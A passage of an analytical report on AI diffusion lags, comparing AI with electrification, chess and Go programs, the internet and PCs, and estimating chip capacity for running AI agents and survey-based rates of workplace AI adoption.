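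If *λ/z* is 4, investment is 0.5% of output, and investment grows by 40% a year while the stock grows by 10%, then official figures understate productivity growth by 3 × 0.005 × 0.30, or 0.45 percentage points. Once investment grows more slowly than the stock, the figures overstate productivity growth.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that AI could explain the whole shortfall in American economic growth in 2017 if each dollar of recorded AI investment came with between $2.70 and $4.10 of hidden investment. They did not measure the actual ratio, but they thought this range plausible because an earlier estimate put the market value of a dollar of computer investment as high as $11.80. In the version published in 2021, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found that counting the hidden assets that accompany computer hardware and software raises the level of American productivity at the end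 of 2017 by 15.9%.

The J-curve theory is hard to test before the predicted upturn, because weak productivity figures could result from either heavy unmeasured investment or a technology that does little. Anyone who uses the theory to explain disappointing figures should say when they expect the upturn.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Plants that used more AI were less productive at first, by 1.33% for each standard deviation on an index of AI use. A method meant to isolate cause and effect gave a loss of about 44%, though this estimate applies only to firms on the margin of adopting. Stocks of unfinished goods also grew, firms bought robots and workers lost their jobs, so the loss was not just an accounting error. Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster than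 other firms.

These surveys mostly predate generative AI, and a system that predicts machine faults is harder to install than a chatbot. They also cover an industry in which only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Plants most often named cost and the lack of a suitable use as obstacles. Still, the initial dip is the best direct evidence that reorganisation delays the benefits of AI, as it did those of electric motors.

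### Are large transitions always slow?

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argues from such cases that large transitions take decades even when their outcome is inevitable. Early versions are weak, suit only a few uses and force people to redesign the systems around them. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Steam engines took more than fifty years to become common in factories and about a century to power ships and trains. The number of horses rose at first, because goods still had to get from the railway station to the farm. Crawford expects AI to raise growth enormously, but over decades.

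This summary of the record is hard to dispute, but it combines two causes of delay that have different implications for AI: the limits of the technology itself and the changes needed to use it. Newcomen's engine burned huge amounts of coal, could not turn a wheel smoothly and filled a small building, so reorganising transport would not have made it usable on railways. The electric motors of the 1890s could already drive single machines, and much of the later delay came from supplying the power and changing the factories. Steam is therefore the better precedent for work that AI still does badly, and electricity is the better one for work it already does well.

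Some uses of AI need no reorganisation. A small publisher who buys illustrations from a freelance artist can switch to an image generator in an afternoon, because the publisher needs only a picture, however it is made. Reorganisation matters when a task is tied to many others, as in a factory or a hospital.

### Which workflows AI leaves to change

Most of the network that AI needs already exists. About three quarters of the world's people were online in 2025, and a chatbot, unlike early email, is useful to its first user even if nobody else signs up. Agents that work across several companies need more, including common rules for connecting to other software. Anthropic published a standard for this, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and its rivals OpenAI and Google adopted it within about six months. By comparison, DARPA's programme took ten years from its start to ARPANET's changeover.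 Even with a shared protocol, however, a bank can still refuse to let a customer's agent into its systems, and getting that permission may take much longer.

Workflows are further behind in adapting to AI. Suppose an insurance claim needs three hours of staff time but takes ten working days to settle because of waits for documents and approvals. A chatbot that halves the staff time saves an hour and a half, but the customer still waits about ten days. Factories that used a new electric motor to turn their old shafts similarly left the rest of the system unchanged. To settle the claim in an hour, the insurer would have to collect documents automatically, let software approve small claims and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

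Changing an office is cheaper than rebuilding a factory. An insurer can try a new procedure on one team for a month and return to the old one if it fails. AI may also do part of the conversion work. Suppliers can help customers make the change. In 1905 Detroit's electricity company lent manufacturers motors and sent engineers to install them for free, much as OpenAI and Anthropic now send engineers to large customers.

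Bad product design can also be mistaken for slow adaptation by users. About a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of paying users used one on a given day. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan cited these figures as evidence that changes in habits and workflows are the real bottleneck. But within days of OpenAI releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that the shares had risen to 7% and 24%. Users did not have to learn a new workflow, because GPT-5 chose the reasoning mode automatically instead of making them select it from a menu.

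### New firms

Devine notes that few factory owners would write off working equipment early, but anyone building a new plant could design it around individual motors and power from a utility. As early as 1897, the Keating Wheel Company built a Connecticut factory with workshops in six wings, which would have been very awkward to power with shafts and belts. If the main obstacle to adopting AI is converting existing operations, new firms might avoid most of the delay.

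The history of electrification only partly supports this argument. Before 1909, building new factories did not quickly solve the problem. Expanding manufacturers still added more direct drive than electric drive because they lacked cheap power and suitable machines. Once they had both, almost all new capacity was electric, but the old plants survived for another decade. A new layout helps only when everything else it needs is available, and competitors using older methods do not disappear as soon as a better one exists.

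McElheran and colleagues found that younger plants also fared better with AI. Older plants suffered much of the initial loss in productivity, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. Among younger plants, greater AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play", particularly for established firms.

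Some firms founded around generative AI have grown very fast with few employees. The Swedish company Lovable, whose product builds apps from written descriptions, reached an annual revenue rate of $100 million in July 2025, eight months after launch, with about 45 people. But Lovable sells software to people who are keen to try AI, so its success is weak evidence of how such firms would do in insurance or medicine.

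Garfield.Law is a more informative case. In May 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised it as a law firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts. It had no partners to retrain or billing system to replace. It still needed the regulator's permission, and it must get its client's approval before each step. It does not let the system propose case law, and its claims go through the courts at the usual speed.

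New firms also take time to grow. American firms aged five years or less employ only about a tenth of private-sector workers. If AI-based firms grew like earlier start-ups, they would still be a small part of the economy in 2031. They may grow faster, and they may need so few workers that their share of employment understates their share of sales. They could also frighten established competitors into reorganising around AI sooner. That is most likely in software, design and marketing, where a customer can change supplier within weeks. A start-up that sells to hospitals still has to wait for them to reorganise, even though it has no old way of working to convert.

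## Software that spreads almost at once: chess and Go programs

Serious chess and Go players took up strong programs very quickly once the programs ran on hardware they could afford. They had little else to wait for, because they did not have to build anything or reorganise their work first.

### Chess: from a supercomputer to a phone

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ over six games. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 480 chips designed only for chess, and nobody outside IBM could use it. IBM refused Kasparov's demand for a rematch and dismantled the machine. Other programmers then reached similar strength on ordinary hardware.

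| Year | Program and machine | Result | Positions examined per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue, custom supercomputer | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ | 200 million |
| 2003 | Deep Junior, commercially available computer | Drew 3–3 with Kasparov | 3 million |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz, PC with two Intel processors | Beat world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 | 8 million |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz 4, mobile phone | Won a Buenos Aires tournament with 9½ points out of 10 | Under 20,000 |

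The hardware delay was therefore about nine years for a PC and twelve for a phone. The phone's tournament result corresponds to a rating of 2898, higher than any human has ever held, but that figure is imprecise because the phone played only ten games, against opponents well below championship standard. The delay also depends on the speed of play. In fast chess, the PC program ChessGenius had already knocked Kasparov out of a tournament in 1994, three years before Deep Blue's win.

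Cheaper chips explain only part of the progress. The phone examined about 10,000 times fewer positions per second than Deep Blue, so much of its strength must have come from better software, which spent less time on bad moves and judged positions more accurately. A forecaster in 1997 who looked only at the price of computing power would have expected a longer wait.

People took up chess programs with almost no delay. The German company ChessBase had sold Fritz to the public since 1991, and good players used it to analyse their games while they could still beat it. Before a match against Fritz in 2002, Kramnik had a copy to practise with for several months, and the rules allowed him to consult it overnight if a game was adjourned. When PC programs overtook the world champion, strong players already owned earlier versions and only had to buy the next one.

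### Go: from AlphaGo to free programs

Programs that could beat the best players came later in Go than in chess, but they spread faster. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Players could study its moves but could not use the program themselves. In May 2017 DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, and then retired the program.

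DeepMind also published its methods, and that October it described AlphaGo Zero, which had learned the game from the rules alone by playing against itself. Other programmers could now build their own versions, and *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes several of them. Leela Zero, released within days of the AlphaGo Zero paper, began by playing at random and improved over the following months as volunteers donated computing time. ELF OpenGo reached superhuman strength after two weeks of training on 2,000 graphics processors. KataGo followed in 2019 and learned about 50 times more efficiently than ELF, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). Only the training needed this much computing power. Anyone could download the finished program for free and run it on a good gaming PC.

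The first free versions were awkward study tools. According to *PGD* (2022), which presents a large collection of professional games, these versions estimated only the chance of winning, which swings wildly in a close game. They also could not adjust to different rules or values of komi, the points that compensate White for moving second. KataGo handled both and also estimated the final score.

According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals now train with KataGo every day, and the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, chooses the same move as the AI more than 37% of the time. Lantz reports in *go lives* that many professionals also play practice games against the AI on their own.

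### How professional play changed

Because Go players record their games move by move, researchers can see when the programs began to affect them. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. For each position they calculated

Δ = V(program's best move) − V(player's move),

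where *V* is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning after that move. The average professional move gave up about 3.5 percentage points.

The gap hardly changed in the 19 months between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero. It then clearly narrowed, but only in the first 50 moves of a game. Moves 51 to 140, where the fighting is most complicated, did not visibly improve.

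Korean players might have improved after 2017 for some other reason, so Shin and colleagues compared them with professionals on military service, who were mostly confined to base and had no access to the programs for at least six months. After the release, players with access improved by 0.278 percentage points per move relative to the conscripts. Over 25 opening moves, that would add up to about seven percentage points. Military service had no significant effect on move quality among players who served before AlphaGo.

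Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from seeing a program's reasoning, such as its expected replies and its estimate for each alternative, and that seeing only its moves did not help. Another possibility is that players benefited because they could test any position they liked. The evidence that AlphaGo's games taught them nothing is also weaker than it first appears. In the comparison with conscripts, the estimated improvement before Leela Zero was 0.076 points, but the margin of error includes the later figure of 0.278. Still, the overall trend suggests that releasing a usable product mattered much more than the demonstration.

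*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found the same kind of improvement over a longer period, using 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played novel moves more often, and these moves were associated with better decisions.

Openings changed most visibly. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, compared the first eight moves in each corner across almost 70,000 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. The four most common patterns made up 8–13% of the total for about 15 years, then jumped to 37%. The pattern that became most popular had almost never occurred before, but soon accounted for 18.7%. The study has no comparison group, but such an abrupt change after years of stability is hard to explain without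 the programs.

At least one change in Go style began before AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much different parts of the board depend on one another. They used KataGo to estimate the links between groups of stones and disputed areas, put these into a matrix and took its largest eigenvalue. A high value means that a single move can affect several areas at once. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, the measure began rising in about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. Cerioli and colleagues note that early programs such as Crazy Stone appeared around 2008, but those programs were far weaker than professionals, so part of the rise may come from a trend that AI did not start.

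None of these studies counted how many players used a program, so we have to infer the end of the deployment lag from their moves. The ten opening patterns that were most common in 2021 made up 52.6% of the openings played by the lowest-ranked tenth of professionals that year, compared with 2.5% in 2003. Some of these players probably copied other people instead of using a program, but AI had clearly reached the whole profession. The lag from AlphaGo's victory in 2016 was therefore at most about five years, and Shin and colleagues' results suggest two or three. For about the first year or year and a half, players had no suitable program. Choi and colleagues date the first one to February 2017, when an older program called Leela came out, while Shin and colleagues use the release of Leela Zero that October.

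### Why the lag was so short

A Go professional can download a program and be using it the next morning without asking anyone, and no regulator has to approve it. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) describes a slower process in large organisations, which have to handle procurement, compatibility checks and training, and overcome resistance from people with established routines. Go professionals also had a strong motive to start, because their rivals could use the same free software to prepare for the next game.

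Fixed rules helped developers as well as players, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules determine who won each one. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Waymo's two decades of development with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that needed about three hours of training to play chess better than any human. The training used thousands of specialised processors, but Waymo's cars could not have learned to drive from rules alone, however much hardware the company used. The rules of chess also stay the same after a program is released, whereas a city's streets change constantly.

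A chess or Go program's mistakes usually do little harm. *Champion Model Is No Go* reports that researchers trained a program to beat KataGo by leading it to end the game too early, as if it had already won, using moves that even a mediocre human player could counter. This serious flaw in a supposedly superhuman system makes almost no difference to a professional who uses KataGo to study openings, because the professional can ignore a bad suggestion or test it by playing on.

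Being able to check a program's answers also lowers the standard it must reach before people find it useful. Suppose a task takes *h* minutes by hand, checking the program's answer takes *c* minutes, and the program is right with probability *p*. If the user redoes every wrong answer by hand, the average time with the program is

c + (1 − p)h,

which is less than *h* whenever *c* < *ph*. Take an hour-long task and a program that is right 60% of the time. If a check takes two minutes, the average falls from 60 minutes to 26. If a check takes as long as doing the work, it rises to 84 minutes and nobody will bother.

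The user could skip the check and accept the errors. If each error costs *L*, this is worthwhile only when the expected loss, (1 − *p*)*L*, is less than the value of the time saved. If the program saves an hour worth $50 and an error costs $50,000, the program must be wrong less than once in a thousand times. A program that is wrong 40% of the time is already useful with the two-minute check, but it would need a 400-fold lower error rate to be useful without it. That improvement could easily take years of further development.

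### Demonstrations that did not spread

Some equally impressive game-playing systems never became common tools. In January 2019 DeepMind showed AlphaStar beating two professionals 5–0 each at StarCraft II, a real-time war game. That April, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team battle game. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days, and it won more than 99% of over 7,000 games. Neither company released its system as a product, and no free equivalent became a standard training tool.

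Players never got Deep Blue or AlphaGo either, so withholding the original does not fully explain this. Chess already had a market for programs, and Go had volunteers with a published method and a game that was fairly simple for a program to learn. Systems that play StarCraft and Dota are much harder to reproduce. OpenAI Five took ten months to train and could handle only 17 of Dota's more than 100 characters. The publishers also revise both games regularly, so a system needs retraining to stay current. Players would also get less use out of such a system. A chess player can pause over a position and ask for the best move, but skill at StarCraft depends heavily on carrying out hundreds of actions a minute. A short lag therefore requires that people can both get the system and use it conveniently.

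Chess programs spread only among people interested in chess. Early AI researchers had expected more. According to a history of the field quoted by Open Philanthropy (2016), they believed that understanding great chess would mean having "penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior". But Deep Blue's chips could only play chess, and its victory led to no wide economic use. Barnett's warning against inferring general ability from one success is based on this case. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 is therefore the wrong starting point for measuring the delay before AI's economic effects.

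The warning applies less strongly to frontier AI. Programmers built Deep Blue to win at chess, but developers train language models on text about almost everything, and the same model can draft a contract and debug a program. Even game-playing methods have proved more general than one would expect from Deep Blue. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof, which used training methods based on AlphaZero's, solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. But AlphaProof wrote its proofs in a formal language that let software check every step, so it still got a result almost as clear as a win or loss in a game.

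### Which AI tasks resemble a game

Formal mathematics is the closest match. A mathematician can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and software then confirms or rejects it, regardless of who or what produced it. A model that fails nine times out of ten is still useful if the software can discard its failures automatically. People mainly need to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. The software also cannot judge which theorems are worth proving.

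Much programming is similar to chess and Go, because developers can test code quickly and discard what fails. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Code can pass all of them and still contain a security hole or be very hard to maintain, and such problems may not surface for months. Chess and Go are therefore a much better precedent for using AI to write a small script than a bank's payment system. Where the precedent does apply, users can reach frontier models over the internet, so they don't have to wait for a strong enough PC, as chess players did.

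Chess and Go programs are a poor precedent where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer was right. AI Futures Project's *ai as profoundly abnormal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, quotes them on software that predicts crime, insurance risk or the mistreatment of children. Most of it uses simple statistical methods that are decades old, and they found no use of transformers, the type of model behind chatbots. They give safety as a major reason. Such predictions are also very hard to check. If a program rates a child as safe at home, a mistake may take years to discover, and if officials remove the child, they never learn what would have happened otherwise.

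Liability can slow adoption even when people can check a program's output. A Go player who follows a bad suggestion loses at most a game, but an auditor who uses AI must sign the accounts and may be sued if they are wrong. The auditor can compare the AI's figures with the company's records, but the check must be thorough enough to satisfy a court or an insurer, which can use up most of the time the program saved.

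## What software distribution removes from the delay for AI

Frontier AI runs in data centres, so its users don't have to wait for a strong enough PC, as chess players did for nine years. Software distribution also removes most of the delays that held back electric cars. The main remaining physical limit is the supply of chips and electricity to run the models.

### From the end of training to the screen

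Once an AI model has been trained, most of the steps that delay a physical product take almost no time. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 processors in Texas and announced it on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Training produces a file of numbers called weights. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, takes up about 500 gigabytes by the figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), so it would fit on a good laptop's drive.

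| Step | A new electric car | A new model such as Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Making a copy | A factory builds it | The developer copies a file to its servers |
| Shipping | Days or weeks | Answers arrive over the internet |
| Buying a device | The driver pays for the car | Most users already own a phone or computer |
| Installation | The owner may need a home charger | None in a browser, though some programming tools need an update |
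| Replacing the old version | About 15 years | The developer changes the default |

Developers still test a model before release, much as vaccine makers run trials, but they largely decide for themselves how long to test. Staged release can also add a delay. OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations in its cyber-security programme, then to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers over the next few days. 9to5Mac notes that OpenAI released its previous model, GPT-5.6, in a similar way.

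Employers can add a further delay, because an administrator often controls which models staff can use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains that Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, stays off for Enterprise customers until an administrator enables it. But seven days after launch, Anthropic adds it for all staff who already have an earlier Fable model, unless the administrator opts out. Those staff get the new model without any action by their employer, unlike factories in 1900, which kept their steam engines until the owner replaced them.

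A firm may still have to reorganise its work before the model is much use. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* says that most AI systems require businesses to prepare data, redesign workflows and build custom connections to other software, but claims that Astra changes this. That is a sales claim, and OpenAI has been paying engineers to do this work for customers. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes how these engineers helped the tractor maker John Deere, and worked directly with farmers, to set up personalised advice on pesticides.

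### How fast new models replace old ones

Epoch AI examined data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. Nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models there moved to the newest version within two months. For comparison, half of eligible iPhones switched from iOS 17 to iOS 18 in about five weeks, and 70% in about five months.

Developers who use OpenRouter can switch models unusually easily, often by changing a name in their code, but some stay with an older model. Within about a month after the first Gemini 2.5 models came out, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from all Gemini use in Epoch's data to less than half, but was still the most used Gemini model.

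Most people never choose whether to switch to a new model, because the developer switches them. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default on its free and cheapest plans that week. ChatGPT then had a billion weekly users, and probably only a small minority had more expensive plans. In OpenAI's own tests on financial, medical and legal questions, Luna's answers were about 62% less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-5.5 Instant. Hundreds of millions of people could get this improvement without deciding to adopt anything, which has no real equivalent among cars or factory motors.

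### The dispute over ChatGPT's first two months

ChatGPT reached 100 million users about two months after its launch in November 2022. Instagram and Netflix took years longer. People now usually cite a chart of these growth rates as evidence that AI is spreading at record speed.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that releasing a technology is different from diffusing it. A developer can make a new ability available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its effects depend on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. The first users of a much-discussed product mostly try it out of curiosity, and two months is too short for them to change how they work. The chart would therefore look much the same whether or not the usual barriers to diffusion had weakened.

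Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the chart compares unlike products. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter are of little use until others join, so they grow slowly at first, as email did. Spotify was initially invitation-only, and Netflix charged a subscription and started with a limited catalogue. ChatGPT had none of these handicaps and was useful to its first user. Two apps with similar advantages, Pokémon Go and Threads, grew as fast or faster. Threads could recruit from Instagram's existing users, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider it something of a dud despite its early growth.

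These criticisms of the chart are right, but a longer record is better evidence of fast adoption than the chart. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that ChatGPT's user count apparently only doubled, to 200 million, in the year after its first two months. Growth then picked up again. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports a rise from under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 to nearly 800 million that August. Growth slowed after that, and OpenAI reported a billion a year later.

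Epoch AI also estimates that 10% of Americans used ChatGPT weekly within two years of its launch, and 30% about six months later. Based on the trend in household technologies, reaching those levels would have taken 8 years and 10.5 years. The estimate is rough because the number of American users is inferred from the American share of visits to the website, and the comparison with the trend is between individuals and households. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap of several years.

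Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant release has removed the gradual introduction users once had to new technology. In the 1990s, people who could not yet afford a PC often tried the internet at work or at a friend's house, so they had some practice by the time they bought one. They learned more as connections improved and websites multiplied. Each new AI ability reaches people all at once, so they must keep deciding whether to use the latest one. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes adoption feel dramatically faster when it is probably only slightly faster.

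Software distribution probably shortens the delay slightly for large firms and by more than that for consumers. American households spent much of the 1990s waiting for cheaper computers and better connections, so removing those waits should save consumers years. Most large American firms had internet access by 2000 but had not yet rebuilt their operations around it, and instant access would have saved them little of that work.

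### Who uses the strongest models

Narayanan and Kapoor's most striking evidence is that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose a "thinking" model on a given day, almost a year after the first one was released. That figure went out of date in August 2025, when GPT-5 began choosing the mode for users. Daily use of thinking models rose several-fold, according to Sam Altman (quoted in Willison, 2025).

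OpenAI later removed the automatic choice for free users and for its cheapest plan, The Decoder reported in December 2025. Reasoning models can take minutes to answer, and OpenAI said that these users preferred ordinary chat. The Decoder adds that sending more questions to expensive models was costing OpenAI money. Since August 2026, free users have been able to make Luna think for longer, but only by pressing a button.

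No comparable daily figure seems to exist for the strongest models of 2026, but the terms of access suggest that only a minority use them. Anthropic's free plan excludes the Fable models, and Pro subscribers pay for them by usage. OpenAI's Plus subscribers get limited use of Astra in two work tools but not in ordinary chat, according to Notebookcheck. Subscribers who pay $100 a month can send it 50 chat messages a week, and those who pay $200 can send 200. Only about 5% of ChatGPT users paid anything in April 2025. Epoch AI found that about 4% of American adults used any Claude model in a typical week of April 2026, before Fable 5 came out.

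The objection still holds in general, because most AI users do not use the best models, but the cause has partly changed. In 2025, many paying users could choose a reasoning model from their menu but didn't, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on habits. In 2026, price and weekly limits also keep people from using the strongest models, and better habits would not remove those barriers.

Differences between firms provide better evidence that habits matter, because firms can buy the same models. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers by how much text its models generate per active user. In June 2026 the top tenth generated 8.3 times as much as firms in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January. Text volume is a crude measure of value, and agents produce a lot of it, but the typical firm had access to the same models and used them much less.

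### From chips to hours of AI work

Copying a model costs little, but running it for users takes computing power, called inference compute. A rough calculation shows how much AI work the world's chips could do.

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates how many tokens a second Kimi K2.6 could write on all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. The calculation needs four assumptions:

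- The chips, about 3.4 million in 48,000 racks, do nothing else.
- Each AI agent writes 35 tokens a second, a typical speed for leading models when Epoch made its estimate in May 2026.
- Agents run all week, for 168 hours.
- A full-time human worker does 40 hours a week.

For requests that contain 8,000 tokens of text, a GB200 rack can write about 400,000 tokens a second. At 35 tokens a second per agent, that is enough to run about 11,400 agents at once, or roughly 160 per chip. All the racks together can write 20 billion tokens a second, enough for about 570 million agents. Running nonstop, those agents would work about 96 billion hours a week, the same as 2.4 billion full-time workers.

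Long tasks need much more computing, because for each new token the chips must process a stored record of all the text so far.

| Text in each request | Tokens written per second | Agents at once | Hours of AI work a week | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 96 billion | 2.4 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 29 billion | 720 million |
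| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 2.4 billion | 60 million |

An hour here means an hour of running time, in which an agent might do a day's human work or produce nothing usable. Epoch estimates that Meta's employees each used about a million output tokens per day, which is about eight hours of running time at this speed.

The table overstates what the same chips could do with a frontier model. The price per output token of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model when Epoch made its estimate, was 7.5 times that of Kimi K2.6. Epoch guesses that half of GPT-5.5's price was profit and that Kimi's developer charged little more than its costs. If so, GPT-5.5 cost almost four times as much to run, and the 60 million workers in the bottom row would fall to 16 million. Companies also need chips for training and for other kinds of AI. But the calculation covers only about 40% of the world's AI computing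 power at the time.

Chips are plentiful for short conversations but scarce for long agent tasks. Epoch thinks the chips in the table could have handled all the world's AI traffic in early 2026 if requests were short or medium-length. But if every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With the longest requests in the table, the chips could supply only 500 million.

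### How fast capacity can grow

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity. The measure of agent capacity also includes memory and communication between chips, which matter more in long tasks. Epoch AI reported in October that the new computing capacity added each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023.

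Going from the 60 million workers in the bottom row to the world's workforce of about 3.6 billion would require a 60-fold increase. With growth of 4.6 times a year, that would take ln(60)/ln(4.6), or about 2.7 years. With growth of 2.5 times a year, it would take about 4.5 years. If growth continues at anything near these rates, a shortage of chips could delay the wide use of agents by a few years, but not by the decades that electrification took.

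Demand may grow even faster than supply. Epoch estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, though the demand figure is very uncertain because it mixes large and small models. Anthropic's trouble in July 2026 looks like an early sign of shortage. The company had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions, which Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes to worries about computing capacity. It reversed the plan after OpenAI released a cheaper rival, but kept usage limits. The Decoder reported that Anthropic admitted demand had been hard to manage.

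Adding AI computing capacity requires factories, buildings and power lines, so it faces some of the delays that held back electric cars. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory supply as the production bottlenecks in 2025. New data centres also need high-capacity grid connections, far larger than those for fast chargers. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's power use.

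If power companies can supply AI data centres with another 40 gigawatts by 2030, and each rack of 72 chips needs 170 kilowatts including cooling, the extra power could run about 235,000 more racks. Together with the 48,000 in the calculation, that would be about six times as many racks. To reach a 60-fold increase by 2030, better chips and more efficient models would have to supply the remaining factor of ten. That is plausible given recent progress, but a forecaster should not assume that capacity will keep growing 4.6-fold a year regardless of how much power the grid can supply.

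### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.6, its developer cannot withdraw it from them or make it unaffordable by raising the subscription price. A hospital can run such a model on its own servers and keep patients' records in the building, which removes one common reason for refusing to use AI.

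The hospital then has to buy servers, install the model and decide when to replace it, work that a subscription avoids. Kimi K2.6 is far too large for an ordinary PC, because the chips need fast access to all 500 gigabytes of the model. Smaller models are easier to run. In November 2026, Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8, which has 27 billion weights, on a laptop.

Open-weight models also lower the price for people who can accept the performance of slightly older models. One such model, Kimi K2.6, scored close to GPT-5's August 2025 result on Epoch's index of capabilities, and eight points below GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6's developer charged $4 per million output tokens. At 35 tokens a second, an hour of writing is 126,000 tokens, which cost about 50 cents with Kimi K2.6 and about $3.80 with GPT-5.5, excluding any charge for the text the model reads.

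Publishing a good model's weights lets more of the world's existing chips run it. Epoch AI notes that organisations other than the leading laboratories use much of the world's AI computing power. A cloud company in Brazil or India can run an open-weight model on its own chips without a contract with OpenAI or Anthropic. If the strongest models become scarce and expensive, most people may get frontier abilities through open-weight models or smaller commercial ones, some months after the highest-paying customers.

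## Generative AI compared with computers and the internet at the same age

By the second quarter of 2026, 45% of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, for their jobs. To judge whether this adoption is fast, a forecaster needs to know what share of workers used earlier technologies at the same age, which requires choosing a start date for each technology.

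### Counting from the first usable product

In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) measure each technology's age from what they consider its first usable product. They date computers from 1977, when the Apple II and two rival home computers went on sale, and the internet from its commercial opening in 1995. They date generative AI from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text.

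| Technology | Start | Share of American workers using it for their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 1977 | 25% after 7 years, 37% after 12, 46% after 16, 56% after 26 |
| Internet | 1995 | 16% after 2 years, 26% after 5, 42% after 6, still 42% after 8 |
| Generative AI | 2019 | 33% after 5 years, 45% after 7 |

On this clock, generative AI is far ahead of computers and about level with the internet.

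Both authors hold positions at micro1, a company that sells AI services, so the figures are worth checking at their sources. The computer figures come from a Census Bureau household survey and match the bureau's own figures of 24.6% for 1984 and 49.8% for 1997, as cited by Goldschlag of the think tank Economic Innovation Group. If anything, the table overstates PC use, because the survey also counted people who worked at terminals connected to a mainframe.

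The internet figures, which Esposito and Zhang take from government reports of 2002 and 2005, are less certain. Reported use at work rose by 16 percentage points between 2000 and 2001 and then not at all until 2003. A change in how the survey asked about internet use may explain part of that jump.

The AI figures come from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 people. They modelled their question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", on one the Census Bureau asked about computers in 1984. Their published data, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, match the table, with 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 and 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

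However, the 2024 figure has since been revised. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) originally gave 28.1% for that August, about five points lower than the current figure. The comparison with the PC has changed too. The early 2025 revision of the working paper *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that generative AI had spread at work as fast as the PC, but the version published in 2026 found that it had spread faster. Differences of a few points between technologies therefore mean little. Surveys also disagree about the recent trend. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that Gallup, too, finds use at work rising towards 50%, while a third survey shows a recent fall.

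### Other starting dates

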